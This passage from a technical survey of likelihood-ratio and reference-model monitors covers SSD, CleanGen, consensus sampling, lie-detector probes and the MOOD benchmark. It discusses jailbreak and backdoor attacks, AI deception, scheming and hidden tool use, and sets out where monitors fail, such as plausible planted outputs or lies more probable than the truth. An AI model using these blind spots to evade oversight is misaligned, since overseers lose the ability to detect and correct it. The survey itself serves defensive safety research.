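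4. After every seven tokens, the software computes the *match ratio*, which is the share that matched.
5. If the match ratio is low, SSD switches to a safety mode, which considers the top tokens of either model and gives TinyLlama more weight. If it is high, SSD uses a utility mode, which mostly considers tokens that rank high under both models.

The safety mode matters because a large model under attack may rank refusal words so low that the utility mode would exclude them. The average match ratio differed clearly between mathematics problems and harmful requests, especially at the start of the answer. The models behaved more alike later in the answer, so SSD adjusts its threshold as the answer gets longer.

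Wang and colleagues tested attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. These are the success rates with 20 supplied tokens:

| Large model | No defense | SafeDecoding | Large model fine-tuned for deeper alignment | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | not tested | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |

On XSTest, SSD raised Llama-2-7B's rate of mistaken refusals only from 20.0% to 20.8%, while SafeDecoding raised it to 28.4%. SSD also generated each token in 71% to 92% of the usual time, but it lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy in mathematics from 32.3% to 26.5%. SSD did slightly worse than SafeDecoding against other jailbreaks on Vicuna.

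These results measure the whole system, and Wang and colleagues give no recall or false positive rate for the match ratio. Their comparison of match ratios also can't separate the effect of harmfulness from that of subject, because the harmless examples were all mathematics problems. The low rate of mistaken refusals on XSTest is better evidence that the system distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. There is also some evidence that switching helps, since with one fixed scheme, a weight on TinyLlama large enough to stop the attacks severely reduced accuracy in mathematics.

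Two differences could explain why early agreement worked when the ratio over a whole answer did not. The match ratio covers seven tokens at a time, so noise from hundreds of later tokens does not obscure a strong signal in the opening. Each token can also change the match ratio by at most one seventh, so a single extreme probability cannot dominate it.

The choice of reference probably matters more. The reference in *Blink of an eye* would itself comply with harmful requests, so once a jailbreak succeeded, both models favored a harmful answer. TinyLlama, the reference in SSD, still tends to refuse after the opening that gets the large model to comply, so the two models still disagree. SSD is closer to the monitored-minus-trusted design, although its match ratio compares TinyLlama with the composite. Giving TinyLlama more weight in the utility mode therefore makes it agree with the composite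 more often, which can hide an attack. As that weight rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the success rate of the attack with 20 supplied tokens rose from 5.5% to 8.2%.

A direct comparison would score the same answers with both references, over the opening and over the full text. Neither study did this.

### Comparing a monitor with the model's own refusals

A monitor adds little if it flags only requests that the model would refuse anyway. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) therefore treated refusal as a detector in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They gave 15 open models 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, most of them reworded to hide the harm or to make a harmless request look suspicious. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many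 harmless prompts as the model refused.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 24% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Applied to activations from just before the reply, it caught more harmful prompts than refusals did in 12 of the 15 models, with a median gain of 7 percentage points.

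To find out where that gain came from, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt cannot match both models' decisions. The scores taken just before the reply largely matched both, so they reflected each model's own inclination to refuse. Of 38 versions of the activation monitors, only those linked to this inclination beat refusals.

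The researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which also accounted for part of the gain. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals that didn't use the stock phrases.

Neither this study nor the next tests a likelihood ratio. If the reference is an ideal copy of the model without refusals, the ratio is 1/(1 − r), so it depends only on r, the model's chance of refusing. It could catch answers that the model nearly refused to give, but not ones it was fully willing to give. A reference trained on harmful answers might avoid this limitation, and comparing it with the refusal baseline would show whether it does.

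Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, separated the requests a model answers from those it refuses. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent, and sampled eight replies to each from Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once, and 12 of the blunt ones. Two automated graders both rated most of the extra answers that softer wording produced as harmful.

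The table shows recall on the indirect versions, at a threshold that flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users.

| Monitor | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

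Every monitor did worse on the harmful requests that the model answered, which matter more than the ones it refused. AUROC obscured this weakness, as it was still 0.91 for the linear probe. Combining monitors barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. Karne attributes these shared misses to the model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. With the text unchanged, adding the average activation change from indirect to blunt wording raised Qwen3Guard's flag rate on the answered requests from 26% to 100%.

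Li and colleagues tested their ratio only on jailbreaks that the model had answered, so its low recall means that it missed many successful attacks. Their activation classifier had high recall, but this may not carry over to requests that use no jailbreak tricks, such as Karne's indirect requests, because jailbreaks like GCG and many-shot prompting leave distinctive patterns that a classifier can learn.

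Karne also fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. Recall on new indirect requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 89%, but the false alarm rate on XSTest also rose, from 0.4% to 9.4%. When only the harmful requests came in all three wordings, recall reached 98%, but the guard flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. A skewed reference could also learn from its examples to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. To reduce that risk, an operator could include indirect wording in the training data of both the skewed reference and the model it is compared with.

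## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

In the jailbreak tests, a reference model that still refuses was more useful than one that complies. The monitored-minus-trusted design puts the likelihood from a refusing model in the denominator of the ratio. This ratio can flag suspicious text and also limit how often harm occurs.

### The k-times bound

Let p be the monitored model, t the trusted reference and H the set of harmful answers to a prompt. Suppose that no answer in H is more than k times as probable under p as under t. Adding up the probabilities of all answers in H gives:

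p(H) = sum of p(answer) ≤ sum of k × t(answer) = k × t(H)

The monitored model's total probability of giving a harmful answer is therefore at most k times the reference's. If k is 20 and the reference gives a harmful answer once in a million times, the monitored model gives one at most 20 times in a million.

If the limit on the ratio holds for every possible answer, the bound holds for every choice of H. The operator therefore doesn't have to define harm, and the bound covers both an open insult and a security flaw that no reviewer would notice.

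The bound becomes useless when the reference model's rate of harm reaches 1/k. If k is 20, a jailbreak that works on the reference 5% of the time could work on the monitored model every time. The bound also applies to each answer separately, so over 50,000 answers, a limit of 2 in 100,000 still allows one harmful answer on average.

Nobody can check the ratio of every possible answer in advance, but a filter can enforce the limit. The system samples an answer, computes its ratio and withholds it if the ratio exceeds k, so the bound holds for the answers users see. If the system resamples until an answer passes, the answers that can pass become more probable. When half of sampled answers pass, the probability of each passing answer doubles and the bound rises to 4 in 100,000. As with Ville's inequality, the filter must use the probabilities that the software actually sampled from.

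The filter also withholds harmless answers. Suppose both models are safe, but the log-likelihood ratio between them averages 0.1 nats per token on the monitored model's own text. A limit of 20 on the likelihood ratio is about 3 nats, so a typical answer exceeds it after about 30 tokens. At 200 tokens, the ratio is typically nearly 500 million. A strict limit on whole answers is practical only if the answers are short or the models are almost identical.

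The k-times bound uses only the largest possible ratio, so it can be loose when few answers reach that ratio. Kulynych and Asoodeh give a tighter limit for best-of-N selection, in which a developer draws N answers from a trusted model and keeps the one that a reward function ranks highest. If N is 20, no answer becomes more than 20 times as probable, so the k-times bound applies with k equal to 20. Their formula, 1 − (1 − α)^N, was used earlier to limit what a detector could catch. If α is instead the trusted model's rate of harmful answers, the formula limits the probability that the selected answer is harmful.

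| Trusted model's rate of harm | k-times bound | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 20% | 18% |
| 5% | 100% | 64% |
| 10% | no limit | 88% |

For rare harms the two agree.

Such limits are most useful when the models are almost identical. Kulynych and Asoodeh changed only Llama's serving software and estimated limits on how often it would then comply with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The limits stayed within about 5 percentage points of the original rate. A developer who has audited one version could use such limits to bound the other's compliance rate without having anyone judge its answers.

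### Near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses the same inequality to limit copying. For each copyrighted work, it defines a safe model trained without access to that work. Another model is *near access-free* if, for every work and every output, its probability is at most 2^b times the safe model's, where b is a number of bits. Its chance of producing something substantially similar to the work is then at most 2^b times the safe model's.

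This bound works well for copyright because a model that has never seen a long passage is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. If the safe model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.1, its chance of writing the passage is 10^−50, and a million times that is still only 10^−44. The bound works less well for harmful advice, which can take many forms. Even a safe model might give some once in a thousand answers, and a million times that rate is more than 1, so the bound would rule nothing out.

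To obtain safe models, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. For any work, at least one model was therefore not trained on it. They then sample each output with probability proportional to the smaller of the two probabilities the models assign to it, so text that only one model has memorized becomes very unlikely.

In one example, each of the two models produces its own memorized text half the time and otherwise draws from an ordinary distribution that both share. The combined model never produces either memorized text. The factor in its guarantee is 1/(1 − d), where d is the total variation distance between the two models. Here d is 0.5, so the factor is 2.

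A similar split might protect against tampered training data if all the tampered documents fell into one half, though this is an inference. An attacker who contributed many documents would probably get some into both halves. Vyas and colleagues face the same problem with works that appear in many places, and suggest grouping related documents before splitting the data.

Their paper also introduces the filter that keeps drawing answers until one passes. They suggest setting its threshold at the median ratio, so that half of all answers pass. A smoother version accepts an answer above the threshold with a probability equal to the threshold divided by the answer's ratio.

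Limiting the average log-likelihood ratio, which is the KL divergence, instead of the largest ratio gives a similar guarantee only if the log ratio is rarely far from its average. Even then, the bound needs an extra term for the exceptions. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the monitored model and 1 in a billion under the reference. The monitored model is a million times as likely to give that answer, but the answer adds only 0.014 nats to the KL divergence.

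According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. Near access-freeness protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but gives no guarantee across many prompts.

Copyright and safety also differ when the prompt brings out the unwanted text. If a user pastes in a work and asks for a copy, the safe model will print it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable because a model with no access to the work would have done the same. For safety, a jailbreak that works equally well on both models also satisfies the bound, but the answer is still harmful.

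### Consensus sampling

The k-times bound requires the operator to know which model to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, remove that requirement. The operator collects several models and assumes that some number s of them are safe, without knowing which. The system then works as follows:

1. It picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
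2. It computes the answer's probability under every model.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all the values.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After R failed rounds it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models and the operator assumes two are safe. A backdoor makes one of them give a harmful answer with a probability of 0.7, while the others give it with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. When an answer comes up, the system's chance of accepting it is the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. For the harmful answer, this is 0.0015 divided by 0.234, or about 0.6%. For a harmless answer with probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, it is 90%.

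The chance that a round outputs a given answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it. This is no more than the answer's average probability under any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful answers shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the total risk is at most R times that average, whatever the other models do.

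To defeat this method, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more models than the operator allowed for. Kalai and colleagues expect less benefit against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers.

The method can also suppress misbehavior that is invisible in the output. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking text or image so that inspecting the output provably cannot reveal it. But that model gives the output a much higher probability than other models do. Kalai and colleagues prove that unsafe models can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information through one answer, where R is the number of rounds. With three rounds, the limit is two bits, although the total can grow over repeated requests.

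One test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, two ordinary and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with four rounds it always produced an image. The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same model and the third gave its own image a probability of 1. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

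Long text is again difficult because safe models disagree. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Ten rounds bring this down to 35%, but also allow ten times the safe models' risk. For ordinary language models, the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore see more promise in narrow outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), uses the rate at which the system accepts answers to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

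### How CleanGen checks each token

CleanGen avoids the problem of length by judging each token separately in the four-token drafts described earlier. It discards the first token with a ratio of 20 or more and everything after it in the draft. The reference model supplies a replacement token, and the monitored model continues from there.

A longer draft needs fewer passes through the reference but wastes more work when the software discards part of it. If a share q of tokens is suspicious, a draft of n tokens takes n + 1 passes in total and produces (1 − (1 − q)^n)/q tokens on average. With the q of 8.9% that Li and colleagues measured, that is 2 passes per token for drafts of one token, 1.43 for drafts of four and 2.2 for drafts of twenty. Measured generation times followed the same pattern, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93 times normal.

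The CleanGen paper tests its method on five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. As a control, the paper also tests ordinary speculative sampling with the same reference model.

| Backdoor | No defense | Speculative sampling | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors a consumer brand | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Steers the sentiment of answers | 35% | 38% | 2% |
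| Inserts a line into code | 45% | 46% | 0% |
| Chat backdoor, several turns | 65% | 85% | 2% |
| Chat backdoor, one turn | 77% | 74% | 3% |

Speculative sampling is designed to reproduce the large model's distribution, including the backdoor, so adding a second model doesn't help by itself. The benefit comes from rejecting tokens that are improbable under the reference model. The exact threshold hardly mattered, since no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time at thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 50. This suggests that most of the planted text contained tokens with ratios far above 20.

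These results show that CleanGen can repair answers, but not that it can raise reliable alarms. On harmless prompts it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, which usually does little damage to an answer. But even if only 1% of harmless tokens were suspicious, an alarm set off by any suspicious token would flag 63% of harmless 100-token answers, assuming that tokens are independent. Counting suspicious tokens would not solve this. For the backdoor that inserts a line into code, CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens with the trigger than without it, because the planted line was a small part of the program. Li and colleagues report no recall or false positive rate for whole answers.

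The limit on each token also gives no useful bound on whole answers. Ratios multiply, so a limit of 20 per token allows a ratio of 20^10, or about 10^13, over ten tokens. If the reference's rate of harm is one in a million, the k-times bound already exceeds 100% at the fifth token. Keeping a 200-token answer within a factor of 20 would require an average limit of 1.015 per token, which ordinary differences between two sound models would constantly exceed. CleanGen's success therefore depends on planted text containing at least one token that stands out.

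### Later tests of CleanGen

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) tested CleanGen on newer models with seven kinds of backdoor, each planted once to produce negative sentiment and once to produce refusals. They compared CleanGen with their own monitor, which blocks a prompt if it finds unusual changes in activations from layer to layer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

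| Model | No defense, average | CleanGen, average | CleanGen, worst case | Activation monitor, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.5% | 1.3% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 3.7% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 12.3% | 32.0% | 0.7% |

CleanGen needed twice the GPU memory because it loads both models. The activation monitor needs no second model, but it blocked 12% to 15% of harmless prompts. With CleanGen, 1.6% to 3.6% of answers to harmless prompts were incoherent. This measure counts only very short, repetitive or garbled answers, so it would miss a fluent answer that CleanGen had made wrong.

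On Gemma, attacks that planted negative sentiment still succeeded 19% of the time on average, compared with 5% for planted refusals. This may be because a negative tone can build up from many words that are each only moderately more probable under the suspect model than under the reference model. But the two kinds of attack succeeded equally often on Qwen, so this explanation is uncertain.

One backdoored Llama model, which Min and colleagues left out of their averages, showed the planted behavior even without the trigger. The results on this model illustrate an advantage of using an outside reference, as CleanGen does. The activation monitor learns what is normal from the monitored model itself, and 77% of attacks got past it, compared with 4% for CleanGen.

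*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that CleanGen reduced the success rates of three attacks on Llama 2 from 90% or more to zero. The reference was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, which is close to ideal. The share of harmless prompts answered correctly stayed at about 18%. That figure is low even without CleanGen because an answer counts as correct only if it closely resembles a single target answer, so the measure might miss a moderate loss of quality. Liu and colleagues warn that the result may not hold without a trusted reference suited to the task.

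CleanGen can miss a planted output that is also a plausible answer. Since no probability exceeds 1, a token can reach a ratio of 20 only if the reference gives it a probability of 5% or less. Suppose a backdoor makes a model sort certain news articles into the wrong category. If the reference gives the wrong category a probability of 8%, the ratio is at most 12.5 and the label passes. A planted refusal of a borderline request could pass for the same reason. The formula therefore implies that a reference offers less protection when its probability is spread over several answers.

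### Choosing the reference

CleanGen's reference model can have a backdoor of its own, as long as it lacks the one in the monitored model. Li and colleagues paired backdoored models with references that contained a different attacker's backdoor, and attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time in all six pairings. But if the same trigger raises a planted token's probability to 0.9 in the monitored model and 0.6 in the reference, the ratio is only 1.5 and CleanGen doesn't intervene.

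A reference model fine-tuned from the same base as the suspect model, on similar data, agrees with it on most harmless text, which keeps false alarms low. But a backdoor in the shared base or data may be present in both models. A reference from an unrelated developer is less likely to share a backdoor, but it differs more from the suspect in wording and ability.

A weaker reference can also lower the quality of answers, because it replaces tokens that only the better model could get right. Li and colleagues built references from four versions of Llama and measured helpfulness on MT-Bench. The model with the multi-turn chat backdoor scored 6.31 without a defense. Its score fell to 6.07 with the weakest reference, built from the 7-billion-parameter version of the original Llama, and rose to 6.56 with the strongest, built from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. An operator with a stronger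 clean model could use that model to answer instead, so the more realistic case is a weaker reference that lowers quality somewhat.

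## Tests on deception and unforeseen failures

CleanGen stopped most backdoors because the planted text contained tokens that a clean model would rarely write. The same approach might miss a lie, since a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words.

Whether a model's statement is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true. On a common definition, an AI lies when it states something it believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model that is merely mistaken does not deceive in either sense.

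### The same sentence, true and false

Suppose a user asks two models a chemistry question and both reply "I don't know." The first model doesn't know the answer, while the second does and is concealing it. The skewed-minus-trusted score is the same for both because it depends only on the prompt and the reply. Scores that include the monitored model's own probabilities may also be identical, since both models could give the reply a probability of 0.9, the first out of ignorance and the second because it has learned to conceal what it knows. Kempf and colleagues note a related limit, that no method of comparing models through an API can find a difference that never appears in the outputs.

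The strongest reply to this argument is that a lie belongs to a pattern of choices, and a reference trained to deceive may have learned the pattern. Suppose both reference models are copies of the monitored model, so that they share its knowledge. One has learned to conceal what it knows and the other to answer honestly. With invented probabilities for the reply "I don't know":

| Question | Deceptive copy | Honest copy | Ratio |
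|---|---|---|---|
| One the model can answer | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 |
| One it cannot answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

The words are the same in both rows, but the ratio separates the lie from the honest reply because the honest copy would have answered the first question. This works only if the reference models know roughly what the monitored model knows. An outsider who compares two unrelated open models doesn't have that advantage.

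The deceptive copy also has to learn the right pattern of deception, and researchers mostly study lies that a prompt has asked for. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared these instructed lies with spontaneous ones, which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told when a scenario gave it an incentive to lie but no instruction to. The directions in the model's activations for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception. When probes also had to tell fabrications from omissions, the one trained on instructed deception recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

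These results come from one model and from activations, not text probabilities. They do suggest training a skewed reference on spontaneous lies where possible.

### Which examples count as deception

Researchers have to decide which examples are lies before they can train a deceptive reference model or test a monitor. Smith and colleagues argue that, for three reasons, researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

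A model that seems deceptive may only be responding to a cue. One existing model gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but it has probably learned to respond to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell a learned response from deception, a researcher has to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behavior changes too. Deception depends on those beliefs, just as a bluffing poker player would act differently if the opponent seemed certain to call.

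A second difficulty is that researchers often elicit lies by placing a model in a fictional scenario, where it may simply be playing a role. A third is that a prompt can change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

A reference model trained on any of these examples could still learn something useful, but the operator would not know whether it had learned to recognize strategic deception or a model following a script.

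*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measures inconsistency instead of intent. It gives models puzzles about chains of links, some of them broken, and compares a model's answer to a complex question with its answer to a simpler follow-up. A contradiction suggests that the first answer did not express what the model represents as true. This test needs an extra question, whereas a likelihood ratio uses only the original text.

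### Lies that are more probable than the truth

Safety-trained models usually assign honest answers a higher probability than lies, so a lie detector can appear to work by flagging improbable answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors in cases where this shortcut fails.

Three open models answered questions in two roles, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The study defines the character's false answers as lies, even though the model is playing a role, because they contradict what the default assistant consistently states and because a false answer can harm the user whatever produced it. On average across the personas, the honest answer was more probable in 83% of pairs.

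They then built a set of questions that reverses this relationship:

1. The model sees a series of simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether 7 is prime, each with the correct answer printed beside it.
2. A wrong answer earns one point and a right answer earns none.
3. The conversation already contains 16 answers, nearly all of them wrong.
4. The researchers add either the honest or the false answer to a final question, and the detector scores it.

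The false answer was more probable in all 100 pairs. False answers had a mean log-likelihood of −0.001, compared with −4.383 for honest answers. A detector that flags the less probable answer would flag the honest one in every pair.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested their own probe and nine earlier ones, counting two versions of one design. The table shows the AUROC for separating honest answers from lies. The two persona columns are for Llama 3.3 70B. In the first, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. In the second, both follow the character's prompt, so the prompt does not reveal which answer is false.

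| What the probe learned from | Personas, own prompts | Personas, same prompt | Probable lies, Llama 3.3 | Probable lies, Gemma 3 | Probable lies, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.592 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 0.870 | 0.302 |
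| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.526 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.471 | 0.788 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.257 |
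| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.573 | 0.476 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

Among the earlier probes, only the one based on a follow-up question handled probable lies well on every model. Yet on Llama it fell far below chance when both persona answers followed the same prompt. Another test partly explains such failures. Its prompt requests a sum in square brackets, and the two candidate answers are the right number in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly rated the wrong number in the requested brackets as the honest answer. The ninth scored 0.956, but it had ranked most of the persona answers backwards.

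The new probe trains on simple facts and on questions with prompts that require the wrong answer, which makes the lie both more probable and more obedient than the truth. This training keeps the probe from using probability as a shortcut, so its near-perfect scores on probable lies are unsurprising. Its results on personas are better evidence. It averaged at least 0.900 on every model, although its score for one character, a British wizard, fell to 0.693 on Gemma 3.

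The study does not test a likelihood ratio, because all of these detectors read activations. But its results show that the skewed-minus-monitored design would fail on the probable lies. The monitored model gives the false answer a mean log-likelihood of −0.001, and no reference can give it more than 0, so the log-likelihood ratio averages at most 0.001. A trusted copy that reads the same game would probably also give the false answer a high probability.

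An operator could show the trusted reference only the final question. If the question is whether 11 is prime, "No" then becomes improbable under the reference, and the monitored-minus-trusted score rises. However, the monitor would also flag cases where a user deliberately asks for a wrong answer, for example to write a quiz. Nobody appears to have tested this remedy.

### What log-probabilities add to the text

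Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much lie detection improves when an auditor can see a model's log-probabilities. They used four open models and an existing set of transcripts. In the main setting, a system prompt tells the model to be truthful or to deceive, and the user asks whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly.

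Small neural networks learned to spot the lies from the question and the reply, without seeing the system prompt. The first version used only word counts. The second added eight numbers, including the mean and lowest log-probability of the reply's tokens, the model's average uncertainty and the length of the reply. The third added activations from one layer near the model's output. These are the AUROCs with 3,000 transcripts and the largest detector:

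| Model | Text | Text and log-probabilities | With activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 |

Log-probabilities added 0.04 on average, and activations added almost twice that on top. With only 100 transcripts, the averages were 0.698, 0.727 and 0.924. The text column uses word counts, which discard word order, so a language model given the reply might do better, and log-probabilities might then add less.

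Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained detectors on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In one setting, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question. The reply counts as a lie if it differs from the model's answer under neutral conditions.

| Model | Text | Text and log-probabilities | With activations from six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.411 | 0.570 | 0.492 |
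| Mistral | 0.455 | 0.558 | 0.471 |
| Qwen | 0.530 | 0.762 | 0.743 |

Here log-probabilities added 0.10 to 0.23, more than they had on familiar lies, and adding activations made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest this is because the eight numbers are less specific to one kind of lie than activations are. Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the average AUROC across all the unseen kinds of lie by 0.033 with log-probabilities and lowered it by 0.015 to 0.028 with activations.

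The gain on multiple-choice lies may come from detecting uncertainty rather than deception. The reply is a single letter, so the text contains almost no information. A model that is unsure of the answer may switch letters between two conditions without intending to deceive, and its low confidence would then predict the label. Even with the gain, detection on Llama and Mistral was only slightly better than chance.

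Another unseen kind of lie was denying knowledge of an answer, which closely matches the "I don't know" example. The text alone gave AUROCs of 0.539 for Llama, 0.405 for Mistral and 0.628 for Qwen. Full access to the activations raised them to 0.559, 0.678 and 0.870. For Llama, the activations hardly helped this detector tell a false denial from an honest reply.

The study shows that token probabilities contain some evidence of lying. Because all eight numbers came from the monitored model, it does not show whether using a second model would reveal more.

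### The MOOD benchmark

A monitor for unforeseen failures is hard to test because commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on most known kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues address this with MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026. Developers may build a monitor using only a pretrained model, about 534,000 ordinary instruction examples, and the 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. They then test it on seven kinds of failure that this training set leaves out.

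Feng and colleagues checked the separation by using a language model to search samples of the training data for each failure's defining property. The model marked under 1% of conversations as matches for most kinds of failure, and many of those matches were mistakes. The highest rate was 7.8%, for replies that try to control the user. The test conversations also overlap with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor can't detect the failures simply by flagging long or complicated conversations.

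Their main monitor is a safety classifier built on Gemma 2 9B. They combine it with detectors of unfamiliar text:

combined score = classifier score + λ × unfamiliarity score

They choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the tuning does not use the unseen failures. One unfamiliarity score is perplexity under a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe conversations, adjusted for how much the safe activations vary. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations.

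| Test set | What the assistant does | Classifier | With perplexity | With activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | Gives ordinary harmful replies | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user and reinforces false beliefs | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and hides it from the user | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
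| Controlling | Subtly pushes the user toward harmful actions | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| False tool reports | Claims success after an error, or invents a tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Calls tools for its own ends without telling the user | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Published average | | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

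The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unseen failures alone, adding perplexity raised recall from 31.3% to 36.3%. The gain was largest on jailbreaks (15 percentage points) and was about 9 points on sycophancy and scheming.

The combined monitor caught 0.1% of tool deception and insecure code failures, while flagging conversations at random would catch 1%. The monitor therefore rated these failures as more normal than ordinary safe conversations. Code and tool calls follow strict formats, which may make them easy to predict.

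The scheming result is less impressive because the monitor reads the assistant's reasoning, in which the assistant writes out its hidden goal and its plan to avoid detection. A model that deceived without writing down a plan would be harder to detect.

Perplexity raised the published average for all six base models, by 0.2 to 5.4 points. Training the classifier on more kinds of failure also helped, but unevenly. When Feng and colleagues added the other six test sets to the training data, the Gemma 2 9B classifier's recall rose from 37% to 82% on scheming and from 3% to 41% on hidden tool use. Part of the gain on hidden tool use probably came from training on the similar set of false tool reports. Recall reached only 1.9% on insecure code. A skewed reference trained on many known failures might have similar gaps.

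MOOD's perplexity detector uses only one model, so these results neither support nor refute a likelihood-ratio monitor.

### How averaging hides a short lie

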